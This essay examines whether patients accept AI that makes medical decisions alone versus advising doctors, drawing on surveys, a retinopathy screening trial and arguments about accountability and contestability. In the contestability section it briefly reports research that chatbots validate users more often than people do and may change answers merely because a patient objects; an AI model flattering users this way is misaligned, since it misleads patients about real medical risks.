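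Researchers asked people how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm identifies skin cancer, and then asked them to explain it. Someone might at first think the doctor simply looks at the mole and recognises cancer. Once they try to say which features the doctor looks for and how the doctor combines them, they discover that their sense of understanding was an illusion. Trying to explain the decision lowered people's confidence in their understanding more for the doctor than for the algorithm, because they had not claimed to understand the algorithm to begin with.

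Patients usually can't follow a doctor's reasoning or an AI's, so the objection that AI is a "black box" is a weaker reason to prefer a doctor than it sounds. Cadario and colleagues also found that a brief explanation of how an algorithm works made people more willing to use it. Li and colleagues found no such benefit from letting users see how an AI system works, but only seven of their comparisons involved AI that allowed this, too few to settle the matter.

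One advantage doctors have is that patients can question them. A doctor may not be able to describe exactly how they recognised a melanoma, but they can say what worried them, listen to an objection and order another test. Many AI systems now answer questions too, but a fluent answer from an AI system or a doctor may not describe how they reached their conclusion.

### Giving up control

AI that decides alone also takes a decision away from someone. Schaap and colleagues tested how much this matters by asking people whether they preferred an algorithm or a human expert. Each either made the decision for the participant or gave advice and let the participant decide. The expected result of each was also either good or poor. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

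In the first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing part of their income. Their preference shifted towards the algorithm by half a point when they could overrule it, and by 2.4 points when its expected return rose from 3% to 21%. In the second experiment, 210 people had a real pound to invest, and being able to overrule the algorithm made no detectable difference.

In the third experiment, which was about choosing a romantic date, control mattered far more. Participants' preference for the algorithm was 1.7 points higher when they had the final say over its choice, and 1.3 points higher when its matches were 95% accurate instead of 75%. When the algorithm only advised and the human expert would decide for them, their average rating clearly favored the algorithm, at 5.55. It fell to 2.22 when the algorithm would decide and the human expert would only advise.

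People's wish for control depends on the decision, and in dating it was strong enough that they chose a machine over a human. The investment results probably understate this wish, because the gap between a 3% and a 21% return is so large and only a pound of real money was at stake. Schaap and colleagues did not test a medical decision. A diagnosis has a correct answer, as an investment does, but choosing a treatment can be as personal as choosing a partner.

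People can value control even when using it makes the result worse. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. In one game an AI system recommended offers, in another it commented on the player's own offers, and in a third it could make offers by itself. Although the AI bargained better than people did, 44% of players liked the game in which it recommended offers best, and only 19% preferred the one in which it could make offers for them.

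The groups' total gains rose significantly only when the AI could act by itself. Players with an adviser often changed or ignored its offers, and the offers they made instead were worse on average. Overriding the adviser may not have been a mistake for the individual player, though, because the evidence that people gained personally from letting the AI act was only suggestive, and much of the benefit went to their trading partners.

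People may also want to keep a task because they enjoy it. In a US survey of 289 people (*What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 2026), those who worried about losing personal fulfilment were less keen on automation. The Microsoft developers who wanted to keep work they identified with seem to have felt the same way. This explains little about patients, because diagnosis is not usually a task they do for fulfilment.

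The wish for control can't fully explain why patients want a doctor in charge, because a patient who wants the doctor to make the final decision is asking for someone else to have control. Patients can still question the doctor and refuse the treatment, but they could also refuse a treatment that AI chose.

### Options from AI, recommendations from experts

In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked lay people about four ways of giving advice on health and finance. Participants consistently rejected advisers that restricted their freedom to choose, whether human or AI. They preferred that AI give only information and that human experts also give a recommendation.

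For a patient with early prostate cancer, the AI would explain the options of surgery, radiotherapy and careful monitoring, with the risks of each. The doctor would do the same and then recommend one, such as monitoring. People may therefore not want AI even to give advice, at least when it speaks to them directly, though most experiments treat that role as harmless.

This seems to conflict with Logg and colleagues' finding that people follow an algorithm's advice more closely than a person's. But people may give weight to a recommendation they would not have asked for. The kind of advice may matter too, since a numerical estimate depends less on personal values than a choice of treatment does.

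Wiesenfeld and Nov conclude that people assign different roles to AI and to human experts. Their conclusion is consistent with the views of the patients in 43 countries who wanted AI and physicians to work together, with the physician deciding. The AI would give the physician information, and the patient would hear a recommendation from a person.

### Someone to answer for the decision

When patients explain their views at length, they often ask for a person who checks the AI and makes the decision. Gundlack, Thiel and colleagues (2025) held six discussion groups with 35 German patients in 2022 and 2023 for *Patients’ Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Acceptance, Challenges, and Use in Medical Care*. The patients were generally open to AI, but only if humans supervised it and had authority over decisions. One wanted "someone who checks what the AI has done".

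The patients gave two reasons. They couldn't follow how AI reaches a decision, and they thought a physician could better judge whether the result suited a particular patient. Cadario and colleagues' work casts doubt on the first as a reason to prefer physicians, and the second is uniqueness neglect. The patients also suspected that companies might design AI for profit, and most did not want to be among the first people treated with it. A doctor's approval can't do much about these last two worries, which need independent testing and rules about who pays for the system.

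*Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar demand from workshops with 11 people who have Parkinson's disease and 6 clinicians, where human review of the AI's output was one of the main themes. All the participants had a basic understanding of AI, so the demand does not come only from people who know nothing about it.

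But someone other than the approving doctor may answer for a decision. *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews and questionnaires from 20 people in the UK, most from minority or marginalised groups. To prompt discussion, the researchers described a robotic system that assesses patients in an emergency department and passes its findings to a practitioner to approve, change or reject. Participants saw responsibility for preventing harm as shared but placed it mainly with regulators. All three studies are small and none used a random sample, so they show what reasons people give but not how common each reason is.

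People also doubt that doctors will supervise AI properly. In a November 2025 survey of 524 American adults, *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, about 81% were very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely too much on AI without questioning its results. About 94% said a doctor's formal training in the AI's limitations and errors was at least very important for their trust. The wording invited concern, and the sample had nearly twice as many men as women, but the answers suggest that most people would want more than a doctor's signature.

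The demand for someone answerable reflects a real difference between people and software, since a program can't lose its licence or face a family after a death. Its developer and the hospital can still pay compensation. Whether it is fair to hold the approving doctor responsible is a question for philosophers and lawmakers.

An answerable person could also simply make people feel better. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a field experiment on investment advice, attributes clients' preference for a human adviser working with AI largely to the emotional appeal of having a person involved. Clients did not seem to prefer this because they thought the adviser had improved the advice. If patients react the same way, they may be satisfied with a supervisor who rarely catches the AI's errors.

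### Is it the autonomy itself?

All of these reasons could apply to AI that only gives advice. To find out whether people also object to autonomy itself, Li and colleagues compared advisory and autonomous AI across their whole meta-analysis, which includes 287 comparisons between AI and humans from 136 studies with about 119,000 participants. The AI gave advice that people were free to ignore in 134 of the comparisons, and acted with little or no human intervention in the other 153.

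Overall, people slightly preferred humans to AI (d = −0.15). Acceptance was 0.34 lower for AI that acts than for AI that advises, after the researchers adjusted for capability, moral content, privacy and other differences between the studies. By their conversion, a randomly chosen response to AI that advises would be more favourable than one to AI that acts about 59% of the time.

This is good evidence that autonomy matters, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Without the adjustments, the difference was only 0.17. Most of the evidence also comes from comparing different studies, and researchers who study AI that acts may choose different tasks from those who study AI that advises. The adjustments correct only for differences that Li and colleagues recorded.

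*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, because the same people judged the same AI advisers in several roles. As the roles gave the AI more autonomy, more participants chose not to use it at all. Participants did not always let an adviser act, even when it shared their values and reached the same decision for the same reasons. But the tasks changed along with the roles, so this experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of autonomy either.

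People seem to object more to AI having authority than to the amount of work it does. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* were often content for AI to do large parts of a task as long as they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Li and colleagues found that merely involving users more, for example by having them supply data or adjust the system, made no detectable difference to acceptance. An elaborate questionnaire before an automatic diagnosis is therefore unlikely to make patients feel that a person is in charge.

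People may dislike having anyone else decide for them, whether that is a human or an AI. A good argument for this comes from Schaap and colleagues' dating experiment, in which taking away people's final say reduced their preference for the human expert and for the algorithm by the same 1.7 points.

People probably dislike losing control in general and are especially reluctant to lose it to a machine. Li and colleagues compared acceptance of AI with acceptance of a human in the same experiment, and AI fell further behind when it acted than when it advised. If people disliked human and AI decision-makers equally for taking over, the gap should have been about the same in both cases.

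The additional reluctance (0.34) is smaller than the effect of capability (0.48). If the two effects can be added, people would accept AI that acts alone and has a reputation for outperforming humans slightly more readily than AI that only advises and has no such reputation (a difference of 0.14). The estimate for capability comes from only 21 comparisons, so this small advantage could easily disappear with better evidence.

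## Do people act on this preference, and is it fading?

Most people want a doctor to make the final decision, but a growing number ask a chatbot about their health, and some act on the answer without seeing a doctor. The chatbot only advises these patients, who decide what to do next. Nobody qualified to make the diagnosis checks the advice, so they go without the expert that people ask for in surveys.

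### How many people ask a chatbot, and how many stop there

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. The survey found that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 32% of adults had asked AI for health information or advice in the past year.

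The use of AI for health information is growing quickly. A later KFF (2026) poll found that 29% of adults used it at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024. The other 71% used it less often or never.

Most people who ask a chatbot also see a doctor. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a late-2025 survey of more than 5,500 US adults by Gallup and West Health, a non-profit group. Among people who had used AI for health advice in the past 30 days, 59% had done so to prepare for a doctor's visit and 56% to read up after one. But 14% had skipped a visit because of what the AI told them.

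West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) converts this 14% into roughly 14 million people, but it also estimates that about 66 million adults have used AI for health advice, and 14% of that is about 9 million. Gallup asked 2,407 people, over 40% of its sample, about skipped visits, so the larger number may rest on a broader definition of a user, and the percentage is safer to use than the 14 million figure.

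In KFF's March poll, 42% of people who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other provider, nor did 58% of those who had asked about their mental health. Gallup counted only people who would otherwise have gone to a doctor. KFF's figures seem far higher partly because they cover everyone who didn't follow up over a whole year, including people with simple questions, such as how much protein to eat. Some of the people Gallup counted were probably right to stay at home, because good advice about a cold should save a visit to the doctor.

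People can act on AI's advice without trusting it much. Only 4% of the recent users in Gallup's survey strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, and about a third distrusted it. AP (2026) describes Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan who asks ChatGPT about symptoms from her weight-loss injections instead of calling her doctor. Someone in her position may think the doctor would give a better answer, but that the difference doesn't justify a phone call.

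### Can people tell good advice from bad?

This would matter less if people could recognise a bad answer. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were confident they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot. Among people who used AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar and colleagues tested how lay people judge such answers. They took 150 medical questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had a language model answer the same questions. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers as highly accurate and the other 44% as less accurate. The lower rating generally meant that most of the four had doubts about the answer.

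In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with an answer, without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written it.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and were about as willing to follow them. One exchange suggests why people can accept a weak answer. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, and described how to drain it. The AI replied that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to, which sounds sensibly cautious to someone who doesn't know where the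 air comes from.

Participants didn't know which answers came from the AI, so the experiment doesn't show blind faith in machines. They also found the AI's answers easier to understand, and may have mistaken clarity for accuracy. The doctors' replies were a few dozen words typed for a website, so a real consultation might have done better. The language model dates from 2024 at the latest, and today's chatbots make fewer such mistakes, but making fewer mistakes doesn't make the remaining ones easier for a patient to spot.

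In another experiment, Shekar and colleagues randomly told participants that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels made little difference overall, but people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. Physicians showed a stronger bias, rating AI answers as less accurate than doctors' answers when they knew the source but not when they didn't. Only nine physicians took part in that comparison.

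### An eye test without an eye doctor

Chatbots leave the decision to the patient, but in an automated test for diabetic retinopathy, the AI makes the diagnosis and no doctor reviews it before the patient hears the result. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness. Early treatment usually prevents this, but the disease has no symptoms at first, so people with diabetes need regular eye exams even if they see well.

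Many people with diabetes don't get regular eye exams, and for them the alternative to AI is often no exam. *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* reports that 66% of American adults with diabetes have a yearly exam. In Denmark, 36% of people with type 2 diabetes missed their recommended screening interval in 2023, according to *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*.

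The test, originally called IDx-DR, takes place where patients already go for their diabetes. A staff member photographs the back of each eye, and the software reports whether it found disease that needs a specialist's attention. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist for the usual examination. In Liu and Liu's scheme, this is bounded delegated action (A3). In April 2018 the test became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty to win FDA authorisation, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the test, which is unusual, and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it.

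The FDA based its decision on a trial of 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Specialists at a reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes for comparison. The software flagged 87.2% of people with the disease (its *sensitivity*) and cleared 90.7% of people without it (its *specificity*). It could produce a result for 96.1% of people.

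About 24% of the participants had the disease. In 1,000 similar people with usable photographs, the test would correctly flag about 208 and miss about 30. It would also flag about 71 people who don't have the disease. A specialist would soon discover those false alarms, but nobody would recheck the people the software clears. The 30 or so missed patients would go home reassured and might learn of the mistake only at a later exam or when their sight gets worse.

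In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024), Wolf, Channa and colleagues tested whether patients accept this service when a clinic offers it. They randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to two groups. One group had the AI exam during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The other received a referral to an eye specialist and an explanation of why the exam matters. All 81 people in the AI group completed the exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months.

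The 100% figure is less remarkable than it looks, because everyone in the trial had already agreed to take part and those in the AI group could have the exam before they left the building. The refusal rate is more telling, since only six of the 170 eligible patients declined to join a trial that gave them an even chance of an AI diagnosis. Afterwards, 85% of the AI group said they would be likely to choose the AI exam next time, and 57% said the same of an exam by a specialist. These were separate questions, so many patients would evidently have been content with either.

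Wolf and colleagues also report that 64% of the patients with a positive AI result went on to see a specialist, compared with 22% of the referral group. This comparison makes the AI look better than it should, because the patients with a positive result had just learned that they might have an eye disease, and the referral group had no such warning. Based on the accuracy figures from a retina specialist's review of the images, about 15 of the 25 positive results were false alarms. The FDA had not cleared the software for patients this young.

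The trial compared an exam on the spot with an appointment elsewhere, so it can't separate the appeal of AI from the appeal of convenience. A clinic that took the same photographs and sent them to a human specialist might have done just as well. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes an experiment in Rwanda that comes closer to separating the two. The 275 patients, whose AI screening showed that they needed a specialist, either got the AI's result immediately or waited for a human to grade their images. Of those who got the result immediately, 51.5% took up the referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited.

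Both groups had the same kind of screening, so an easier exam can't explain the gap in follow-up. The review *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* links better follow-up to immediate results and the chance to counsel patients while they are still in the clinic. The difference in Rwanda only just reached statistical significance. But if patients did take an AI's result less seriously than a person's, the benefit of getting it immediately was large enough to outweigh that.

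### Two findings that seem to conflict

People may accept AI more readily as they get used to it. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI than to the alternative (Cohen's d = −0.21). If one response to AI and one to the alternative were picked at random, the response to AI would be more favourable about 44% of the time.

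Responses to AI became less negative over the years, especially judgments of its competence, and the aversion was close to zero in the most recent studies. It was also weaker in more realistic studies. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that resistance depends on context, changes rapidly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. Participants who read one sentence about "an algorithm" have little to judge except the label, while those who use the algorithm can see what it does.

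Calling the resistance an "artifact" is a rather strong claim. Smaller effects in realistic studies suggest that artificial ones exaggerate resistance, but some of it could still be real. An average near zero can also include strong objections in particular fields, and Zehnle and colleagues found more negative responses in transport and public safety than in business. A trend across different experiments may partly reflect changes in what researchers studied, for instance if they moved from robots, which people like least, to software.

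*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports a Swiss survey that suggests the opposite. The researchers put the same questions to 1,514 adults in early 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, and to 1,488 in mid-2023, after it. They weighted both samples to match the Swiss population. The questions covered seven decisions: spotting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, stopping a patient's therapy and releasing a prisoner.

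Averaged over the seven, the share of answers that called a decision by AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. Baumann and colleagues also asked what the best way to make each decision would be:

| Best way to decide | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, and a human checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Human decides, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
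| Human alone, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Support for AI that decides alone fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant, and support was already so low that it had little room to fall. For stopping a patient's therapy, only about 3% accepted AI without human oversight. The clearest change was that more people wanted no AI in the decision.

The survey can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, since much else happened in those 17 months. Baumann and colleagues suspect that news coverage of chatbots' errors and biases contributed. The second wave is also more than three years old, and its participants answered questions about imaginary decisions.

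Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Zehnle and colleagues measured the gap between people's responses to AI and to an alternative, across a wide range of products and services. The Swiss participants judged whether AI should make particular decisions, most of which could seriously harm someone. A person can come to think that AI is as good as a doctor at reading scans and still believe that it should not decide when to stop treatment. The gap can also close while acceptance of AI falls, if confidence in the alternative falls even more.

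Findings would contradict each other only if they came from studies that covered the same decision, asked about it in the same way, and ran over the same years. On present evidence, doubts about AI's competence are fading, but the wish for a person to make grave decisions is not clearly fading too. The American patients who valued a clinician's presence so highly took part in their study two years after ChatGPT appeared.

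### What outweighs the wish for an expert

Most people who use AI for health advice do so because it is quick, not because they think it is better than a doctor. In KFF's March poll, 65% of users said a major reason was getting quick or immediate advice, while only 18% said a major reason was that AI's information was as reliable as a provider's. In the Gallup survey, 71% of recent users wanted a quick answer and 42% wanted help outside normal business hours.

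Cost matters to a smaller group. About 27% of recent users in Gallup's survey had turned to AI partly because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% because they couldn't. Being unable to pay was a reason for 32% of people with household incomes under $24,000, but only 2% of those with at least $180,000. Among users under 30 in KFF's survey, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

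In the Pew survey, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, which suggests that a lack of access isn't the main reason people use them. Most of the richer users can presumably see a doctor as well, so for them a chatbot is a convenient addition. Someone who can't afford the visit is choosing between a chatbot and nothing, so using a chatbot doesn't show that they have stopped wanting a doctor.

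Convenience therefore overrides the preference for an expert quite easily when the question seems minor or a doctor can still step in later. The rash booth experiment left convenience out. Many patients never see an expert if it takes another appointment, as the referral group in the eye trial showed, and AI available on the spot can reach them. But the eye test is a mild case of AI that decides alone, since a specialist examines everyone it flags before any treatment. Patients who accept this test have not agreed to let AI choose their chemotherapy, and the Swiss answers about stopping therapy suggest that very few would.

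## What justifies giving a human expert the final say?

If an AI system could choose cancer treatments as accurately as an oncologist (a cancer specialist), preventing mistakes would be a weaker reason to give the oncologist the final say, though whether expert review improves accuracy is a separate question. Four other reasons would still apply: someone has to answer for the decision, the right treatment depends on what the patient values, the patient needs someone who can hear an objection and act on it, and people may accept a bad outcome more readily when a person made the decision.

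One invented case can test all four. A violinist has had surgery for bowel cancer, and an AI system recommends a chemotherapy drug. The drug would lower the chance of the cancer returning from 25% to 20%, but it leaves 15% of patients with lasting numbness in their fingers. The AI and the oncologist both know these figures, and neither can predict her outcome more accurately.

### Someone to answer for the decision

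If a cancer drug leaves a violinist without feeling in her fingers, she may want to know why her oncologist prescribed it. The oncologist can explain the decision, and can lose their licence if they were careless. The AI's developer and the hospital could also be held responsible, so it isn't obvious why a doctor has to be.

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a machine learns, there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for what it does. On this view, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. With an ordinary machine, someone always has this control. The operator knows from the manual what the machine will do and is responsible when it does that, while the manufacturer is responsible when it does something else. But a machine that learns can behave in ways neither could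 have predicted. Blaming either would then be unjust, and Matthias calls the result a *responsibility gap*.

Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsies. Its programmers made it err towards finding cancer, because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. Some healthy patients will therefore be told they have cancer. Matthias holds that nobody can justly blame the programmers for this if they made the program's limits clear.

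The gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggests. A hospital that uses a program it knows is wrong in 2% of cases can't tell which patients the program will harm, but it knows there will be some. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. Yet people often hold companies responsible for risks they knew only as statistics, such as a drug's side effects. The hospital can answer for its choice to use the program, and its insurer can compensate the violinist, but there may be no one who can explain why *she* got the drug. An oncologist with the final say can explain it, provided they really made the decision.

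In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out two conditions for a person to be really in control. They wrote mainly about weapons but meant the conditions to apply to other systems, such as self-driving cars.

The first is *tracking*, which means that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. If those facts had differed in a way that mattered, it would have behaved differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies by using snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A similar check for the cancer program would be to change the patient's profession from violinist to singer. Numb fingers matter much less to a singer, so if the program gives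 both patients the same advice regardless of how they feel about numbness, it isn't tracking a reason that matters.

The second condition, *tracing*, is that what the system does can be traced to at least one person who helped design it or who uses it. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Control fails if these two kinds of understanding are split between different people. For example, the developers may know that the cancer program learned from very few patients over 80 but assume that doctors will allow for this, while the oncologist accepts responsibility for the prescriptions but doesn't know about the gap in the data.

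Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a person can be in the loop without having control, as when someone presses a button whenever a light comes on. A person can also be responsible for an action without controlling it at the time, as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier choice to drink. By the same reasoning, a medical director who understands a program well and sets strict limits for it could answer for prescriptions that no doctor approved individually. Accountability therefore requires a well-informed person with real authority, but that person doesn't necessarily have to approve every case.

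### Who takes the blame?

Putting a person in charge can also produce a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human in an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person with little control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's first case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level they needed to know, so they relied on the level in a tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the pipe where the trouble began had been causing problems for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the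 reactor. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects to explaining the accident by their mistakes alone.

A doctor who supervises AI can end up in a similar position. BMJ Future Health (2026) describes a specialist who thinks a lump in a patient's thyroid is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the specialist follows the tool, the patient may have unnecessary and harmful treatment. If the specialist overrules it, they must justify the decision in writing and may be liable if the tool was right.

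Supervising AI may also make experts worse at supervising it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI erodes the skills needed to supervise it. After five years of approving recommendations, the violinist's oncologist might be less able to spot a bad one but would still sign the prescription.

One reply is that blame should depend on control. The oncologist should answer for what they could have found out, such as the patient's profession, and the developer for faults that no oncologist could have seen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to pilots, who should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty. If the designers made this check impossible, they are responsible.

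This principle is good but may be hard to apply. Anyone can see who signed a prescription, while finding a fault in a program may take months and several expert witnesses. Developers and hospitals also have an interest in blaming the doctor. Giving an oncologist the final say without the time or information to use it is therefore unfair to the oncologist and doesn't help the patient.

### Which risks are worth taking?

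An accurate prediction isn't enough to decide whether the violinist should take the drug. If 100 patients like her take it, about 5 avoid a relapse and about 15 get lasting numbness. Leaving aside its other effects, the drug is worth taking only if a relapse is more than three times as bad as numb fingers (15 ÷ 5 = 3). Most people would probably say it is, since a relapse can kill. A violinist who can't imagine life without playing might disagree without making a medical mistake.

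In a commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that doctors should have the final say. They accept that AI can already match or outperform doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. But they hold that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, which has no single correct answer. Clinical trials also tend to leave out patients with several illnesses or difficult circumstances, and may not measure what the patient cares about. A good doctor will therefore sometimes depart from the technically correct answer, and they write that "someone must answer for that deviation".

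It is hard to justify the *doctor's* final say this way, because the values are the patient's, and doctors can misjudge them or substitute their own. An AI system could discuss with the violinist what playing means to her, for two hours if she liked, and work out whether the drug is worth taking on her terms. If so, it seems that she should have the final say, with AI to help her.

Parsons and Rodman argue that doctors should have the final say because they have something at stake. They think a clinician who must answer for the result and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". This is plausible, particularly for a patient who doesn't yet know what she wants. The violinist has never had numb fingers, and an oncologist who has watched other patients live with them may help her imagine what that is like.

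But having something at stake can also distort a doctor's judgment. If the violinist goes without the drug and the cancer returns, her family may suspect negligence. If she takes it and her fingers go numb, she has suffered a known side effect that she agreed to risk. An oncologist who worries about being sued may therefore lean towards the drug, whatever the violinist wants. Parsons and Rodman argue their case without testing whether doctors with a stake in the outcome choose better. They add that the doctor's responsibility is real only if the doctor still reasons about the decision.

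Some physicians expect AI to become too good for doctors to keep the final say. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* which argues that AI alone may come to provide better care than doctors who use AI. A commentary from Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm, objects that the essay treats medicine as a set of separate cognitive tasks. The objection has some force, because an AI system could beat doctors at every task that has a right answer and still have no authority to decide how much weight to give a violinist's fingers. But if AI became much better than oncologists at predicting who will relapse, patients could die because an oncologist overruled its predictions. The argument from values doesn't justify overruling them, because it applies only to the choice between risks once the predictions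 have been made.

### Someone who can hear an objection

A decision is *contestable* if the person it affects can object to someone who will listen to their reasons and can change the outcome. The violinist might object that she can live with a higher chance of relapse but not with numb fingers. If the clinic's staff can only repeat the program's recommendation, she can't contest the decision.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes two problems with automating government decisions. An algorithm applies rules fixed in advance and can't adapt them to a situation nobody foresaw. The people affected often don't know an algorithm was involved, or have no real way to inspect and challenge what it did. Green cites the computer scientist Reuben Binns, who argues that justice in individual cases requires human judgment when the decision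 involves ethics and context. Green also acknowledges, citing the legal scholar Aziz Huq, that a general right to a human decision may be unwise.

But contestability may not require a person to approve every case. An appeal after the decision could be enough, and most people would never need one. Some newer algorithms also don't follow fixed rules. If the violinist tells a modern chatbot about her career, its advice may well change.

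An appeal is enough only if someone can undo the decision. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can grant it a week later, but no appeal will repair nerves damaged by a drug, so any review has to come before the first dose. Appeals also help only people who know something has gone wrong, and a patient whose cancer was missed doesn't.

AI that listens is a more serious challenge. But a chatbot may change its answer merely because the patient objected, whether or not the objection was good. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which some AI models validated their users more often than people did when judging the same situations. The violinist needs an adviser who will take her career seriously but tell her if she has misunderstood the risk of relapse. Future systems may do this well. Even then, she might ask for something outside the program's limits, such as a lower dose than its protocol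 allows, and someone would need the authority to approve it.

Contestability is therefore a strong reason to let patients reach a qualified person before anything irreversible happens, but a weaker reason to have that person review decisions that patients don't object to. The exception is when patients can't tell that they have something to object to.

### Does a human decision feel fairer?

The violinist may find it easier to accept her cancer returning if the advice she followed came from an oncologist rather than an AI. Courts provide the closest evidence, because one side usually loses and still has to accept the result. Earlier research found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) found that people see AI judges as less fair than human ones.

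The news site Innovation Origins reports that about 6,000 American adults took part, and that they rated human judges an average of 4.4 out of 7 for fairness and AI judges slightly lower. They saw an AI judge as fairer if it gave people a hearing and if people could understand its decisions. According to Chen and colleagues, people in some circumstances considered an AI court no less fair than a human one. This counts against the claim in The Nation (2026) that AI judges cannot reproduce the feeling of having someone listen to your argument. People seem to value human judges partly for the hearing, which a human judge can also fail to give.

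A later pair of experiments tested what happens when a human judge consults an algorithm but keeps the final say. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to judge decisions about sentences, bail and arbitration. A human made some of these decisions alone, an algorithm made others, and in the rest a human decided after seeing what an algorithm recommended. The researchers also varied whether the human judge's review was thorough or brief (NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*).

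Giving a human the final say closed the gap in perceived fairness completely among White and conservative participants and partly among some others, even when the human did very little checking. This is awkward for anyone who wants to defend human authority, because it confirms that people see a decision as fairer when a person has the final say, but also means that a court or hospital could get this benefit with almost no real oversight.

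Perceived fairness is arguably worth having in itself, particularly if it leads people to accept decisions that someone has to make. Participants who read about a brief review also weren't deceived about how much the judge did. But acceptance is good only if the decision deserves it. A patient who trusts a ten-second review may not ask for a second opinion when she needs one. Legitimacy can therefore support having a human decide, but only the other three arguments give the human a reason to do the work properly.

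The experiments also differ from the violinist's situation in two ways. Participants judged other people's cases, so the results don't show how people react to their own losses. And a court imposes its decision, while a patient can refuse the drug.

### When supervision protects a bad system

Green turns this worry into a general objection to rules that require human oversight. Green surveys 41 documents on government algorithms, including 23 laws or proposed laws, and argues that most research finds that people cannot supervise algorithms as these policies expect. Requiring supervision anyway creates a false sense of security that leads agencies to adopt algorithms they should have rejected.

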